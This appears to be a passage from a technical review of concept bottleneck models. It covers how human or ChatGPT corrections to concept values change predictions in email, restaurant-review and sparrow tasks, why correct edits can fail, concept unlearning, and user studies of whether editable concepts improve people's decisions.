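A correction changes the decision only if it moves the score past the cut-off. If the model had missed a request for a reply instead, and that concept had a weight of 0.3, correcting it would have raised the score only to −0.1, and the email would still have passed as legitimate.

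Tan and colleagues tested such edits on language models with ten concepts for restaurant reviews. Like Koh and colleagues, they set corrected concepts to the 95th or 5th percentile of the training scores, here for "positive" and "negative" respectively, and they added the 50th for "unknown". They took the corrections from the dataset's concept labels, some by people and some by ChatGPT. Before any edits, C3M's BERT model had a label accuracy of 70.6% and a concept accuracy of 94.4%, or about one wrong concept value for every two reviews.

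Label accuracy rose substantially as Tan and colleagues corrected more concepts, and fell as they replaced more concepts with random values. Two random edits lowered accuracy only a little, and mixup training reduced the loss from larger numbers of random edits. They give the accuracies after editing only in a graph, so the exact gain from corrections is hard to state.

The bakery review, which has a true rating of 4 stars, shows one correction in detail. The model, ChatGPT and the human agreed on every concept left out of this table.

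| Source of the values | Waiting time | Waiting area | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Unknown | Unknown | 5 |
| ChatGPT's corrections | Negative | Positive | 4 |
| Human's corrections | Negative | Unknown | 4 |

The human's version differs from the model's only in the waiting time, so that one edit was enough to correct the rating. ChatGPT also changed the waiting area to positive, perhaps because the customer calls the store clean and spacious. The human changed it back, so the model's original value was right. An experiment that takes ChatGPT's labels as the truth would count ChatGPT's mistaken edit as a correction.

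### Why a correct edit can fail

In the email example, the weights apply to plain yes-or-no values. If the label predictor relies on leaked information instead, a correction can erase that information. Suppose the soft score for time pressure is usually about 0.6 in urgent genuine emails and 0.9 in urgent fraudulent ones. Both scores count as "yes" for the concept, but the label predictor has learned to call any email scoring above 0.75 fraudulent.

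Now an urgent note from the payroll department gets a score of 0.4. This wrongly rounds to "no", but the model still correctly classifies the note as genuine. A reader notices the deadline and enters "yes", which the percentile rule turns into roughly 0.9, and the model then classifies the note as fraudulent. The reader was right about the concept, but the edit replaced a score that also carried information about fraud.

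An edit can also fail because the label predictor does not use the concept. Debole and colleagues give the example of makeup and lipstick, which often occur together. If a model recognises makeup well and lipstick poorly, its label predictor may learn to use only makeup. Correcting the value for lipstick then has no effect, even if the right answer depends on both.

The class-label correction that Sun and colleagues use in training CB-LLM teaches the model to keep "rude staff" near zero in favourable reviews, even those that complain about a waiter. If a user notices such a complaint and raises the value, the label predictor receives a combination of values that was rare in training and may classify the review as negative. The user also can't lower the value to record that the staff were polite, because the model has no values below zero.

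Sun and colleagues also list unlearning unwanted concepts as a use of their models. In a weighted sum, a developer can remove a concept's direct influence by setting its weight to zero for every class. If the email model's weight for time pressure were zero, the fraudulent email's score would stay at −0.4 whatever value the reader entered for that concept.

Setting a concept's weight to zero doesn't remove the same information from other concepts. If a developer removes "overpriced" from CB-LLM, other concepts for negative reviews may still respond to a complaint about the price. A fair test would use pairs of reviews that differ only in their comments on price. If unlearning succeeded, the model should treat both reviews in a pair the same way.

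### Whether people make better decisions with concepts

In the experiments so far, a dataset or another model supplied most of the corrections. Bogani and colleagues instead measured how well people make decisions with help from a concept bottleneck. In their first study, 363 participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 participants decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person classified ten items without learning whether their answers were right.

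Bogani and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four conditions. One group worked alone, another saw only the model's label, and a third also saw the model's values for six concepts, such as "time pressure" or "striped chest". The fourth group could also change those values and see how the label changed. The model was always right on eight of the ten items.

The conditions favored correction. The model had a simple label predictor trained independently of its concept predictor, so edits should have worked much as they do in the email example. For the sparrows, Bogani and colleagues chose photographs that showed all six features and checked the annotations by hand.

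| Support | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

All three kinds of support were reliably better than none for emails, but only the two that included concepts were for sparrows. Concepts did not reliably improve on the label alone in either study, since the differences of 2 to 4 points could be due to chance. A participant who accepted every label would have scored 80%, so people and model together did only slightly better than the model by itself.

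Concepts seem to help people most when the model is wrong about an email. On those emails, participants were right 68% of the time with fixed concepts and 55% with only the label. But for sparrows that the model got wrong, the reported averages imply that people working alone classified roughly 69% correctly, compared with 60% for people with editable concepts. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that a wrong label can mislead people even when they can inspect and change the concepts behind it.

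About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did.

| Use of editable concepts | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who never changed a value | 31 of 87 | 30 of 86 |
| Average number of changes over ten items | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| How often people changed a wrong value | 22% | 33% |
| How often people changed a right value | 9% | 5% |
| Accuracy on items with a change | 82% | 88% |
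| Accuracy on items without a change | 83% | 79% |

People changed wrong values more often than right ones, but they left most wrong values alone. Because most of a model's values are usually right, even a low rate of mistaken changes can cancel out the useful ones. At the rates in the table, people would introduce more errors than they fixed unless more than about 29% of the values were wrong for emails, or about 13% for sparrows. This may be why editing was associated with higher accuracy only for sparrows. Some of the "mistaken" changes to emails may be reasonable disagreements, since whether an email has an operational tone is partly a matter of opinion.

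Excluding participants who never edited raises accuracy with editable concepts on the sparrows to 86%, only just reliably better than with the label alone. However, people who chose to edit may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding the same group made no difference for emails, so motivation probably can't explain the whole gain. The sparrow sample was already selective, because they had excluded 38% of the original participants, mostly for failing attention checks or leaving the browser tab too often.

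In both studies, participants who edited concepts were less inclined than those who saw only the label to agree that the system could outperform a novice, perhaps because they had become more aware of its mistakes. Yet the model was 80% accurate, which was better than people working alone in either study.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks help when the task is difficult for the user, the concepts are easy to identify, and the user actually edits them. This is plausible, but the two studies differ in several ways. The email task was more familiar and also used vaguer concepts, so the results can't show which of these made editing less useful.

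Earlier studies provide little to compare this with. Bogani and colleagues discuss one by Furby and colleagues (2025), in which lay people could edit concepts while playing Blackjack. The study found some benefit, especially when the model was less accurate, but it had only 13 people per condition and no group that played without support.

Neither of Bogani and colleagues' tasks involved answering questions about images, so their results may not carry over to systems such as dCluB. People could easily check a clue like "the knife is clean" against the photograph, which should make correction easier. But dCluB's answers come from a large language model instead of a weighted sum, so a person who corrects a clue can't predict how the answer should change.
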